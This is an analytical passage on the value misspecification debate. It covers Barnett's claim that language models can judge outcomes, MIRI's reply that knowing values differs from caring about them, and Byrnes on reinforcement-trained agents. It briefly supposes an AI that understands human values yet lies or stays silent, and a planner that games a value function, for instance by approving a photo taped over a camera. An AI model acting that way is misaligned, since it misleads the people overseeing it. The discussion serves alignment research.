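In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) thinks language models have made one part of the alignment problem much easier than some researchers expected. That part is specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had argued that this would be hard because human values are complex. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

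Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to most ethical questions and usually did what people meant when that differed from what they literally said. He therefore thought it was "probably on a path towards" an adequate solution, though he didn't think the problem was completely solved. He expected that people would soon be able to show a model a possible outcome, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the answers as a value function. Understanding human values wouldn't be enough for this, because a system that understood them might still lie or stay silent.

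The usual reply is that an AI system can know what people value without being motivated by it. Barnett summarises MIRI's researchers as saying that they always expected a capable system to understand human values, and that making it care about them is nearly the whole problem. He admits that this summary is a caricature and may be unfair. He accepts that making a system care remains difficult, but argues that the researchers used to describe two hard problems, specifying the right function and getting a system to pursue it, and that progress on the first matters.

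A commenter on the post explained that knowing may be easier than caring because experience corrects false beliefs, but nothing corrects a preference in the same way. If a robot believes an empty cup is full, it will make wrong predictions, and training will reduce the error. But a robot can predict everything perfectly and still want the red tin to be open.

Another commenter accepted that language models judge ordinary cases well, but thought this was little evidence of what would happen when a much more powerful system searched for outcomes the models would rate highly. The photographs on the kitchen wall illustrate this. A value function that matches human judgement on nearly every plan people would ever consider may still fail when a system compares 100,000 plans. Barnett regards matching human judgement as a reasonable standard, and thinks critics who demand much more have raised their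 standard since their earlier essays.

His proposal also depends on the input the language model receives. If it judges predicted video, it will approve of the photograph taped over the camera lens, as a person would. If it judges a written description, something has to translate the planning system's internal variables into true sentences, which is the task Christiano and colleagues set for the reporter. The kitchen robot could learn from Barnett's function that people would rather have real tea than a picture of it, but to use that judgement, it would still need to connect "real tea" to the right variable in its own world model.

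Byrnes argues that success with language models doesn't carry over to agents trained mainly by reinforcement. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what people write, and its predictions then become its behaviour. If it predicts that a considerate host would offer the guest tea, it writes a considerate offer of tea. An agent trained by reinforcement can make the same prediction without being inclined to offer tea itself. It offers tea only if it has learned that doing so leads to reward. Its motives therefore depend on the reward function, which the designer has to ground in the agent's own variables.

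The distinction isn't sharp, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement after the models have learned to imitate people. If most of a model's behaviour still comes from imitation, its good conduct may be weak evidence of how an agent that never imitated anyone would behave. It would be evidence against Byrnes's view if the model still did what people mean after reinforcement had reshaped much of its behaviour.
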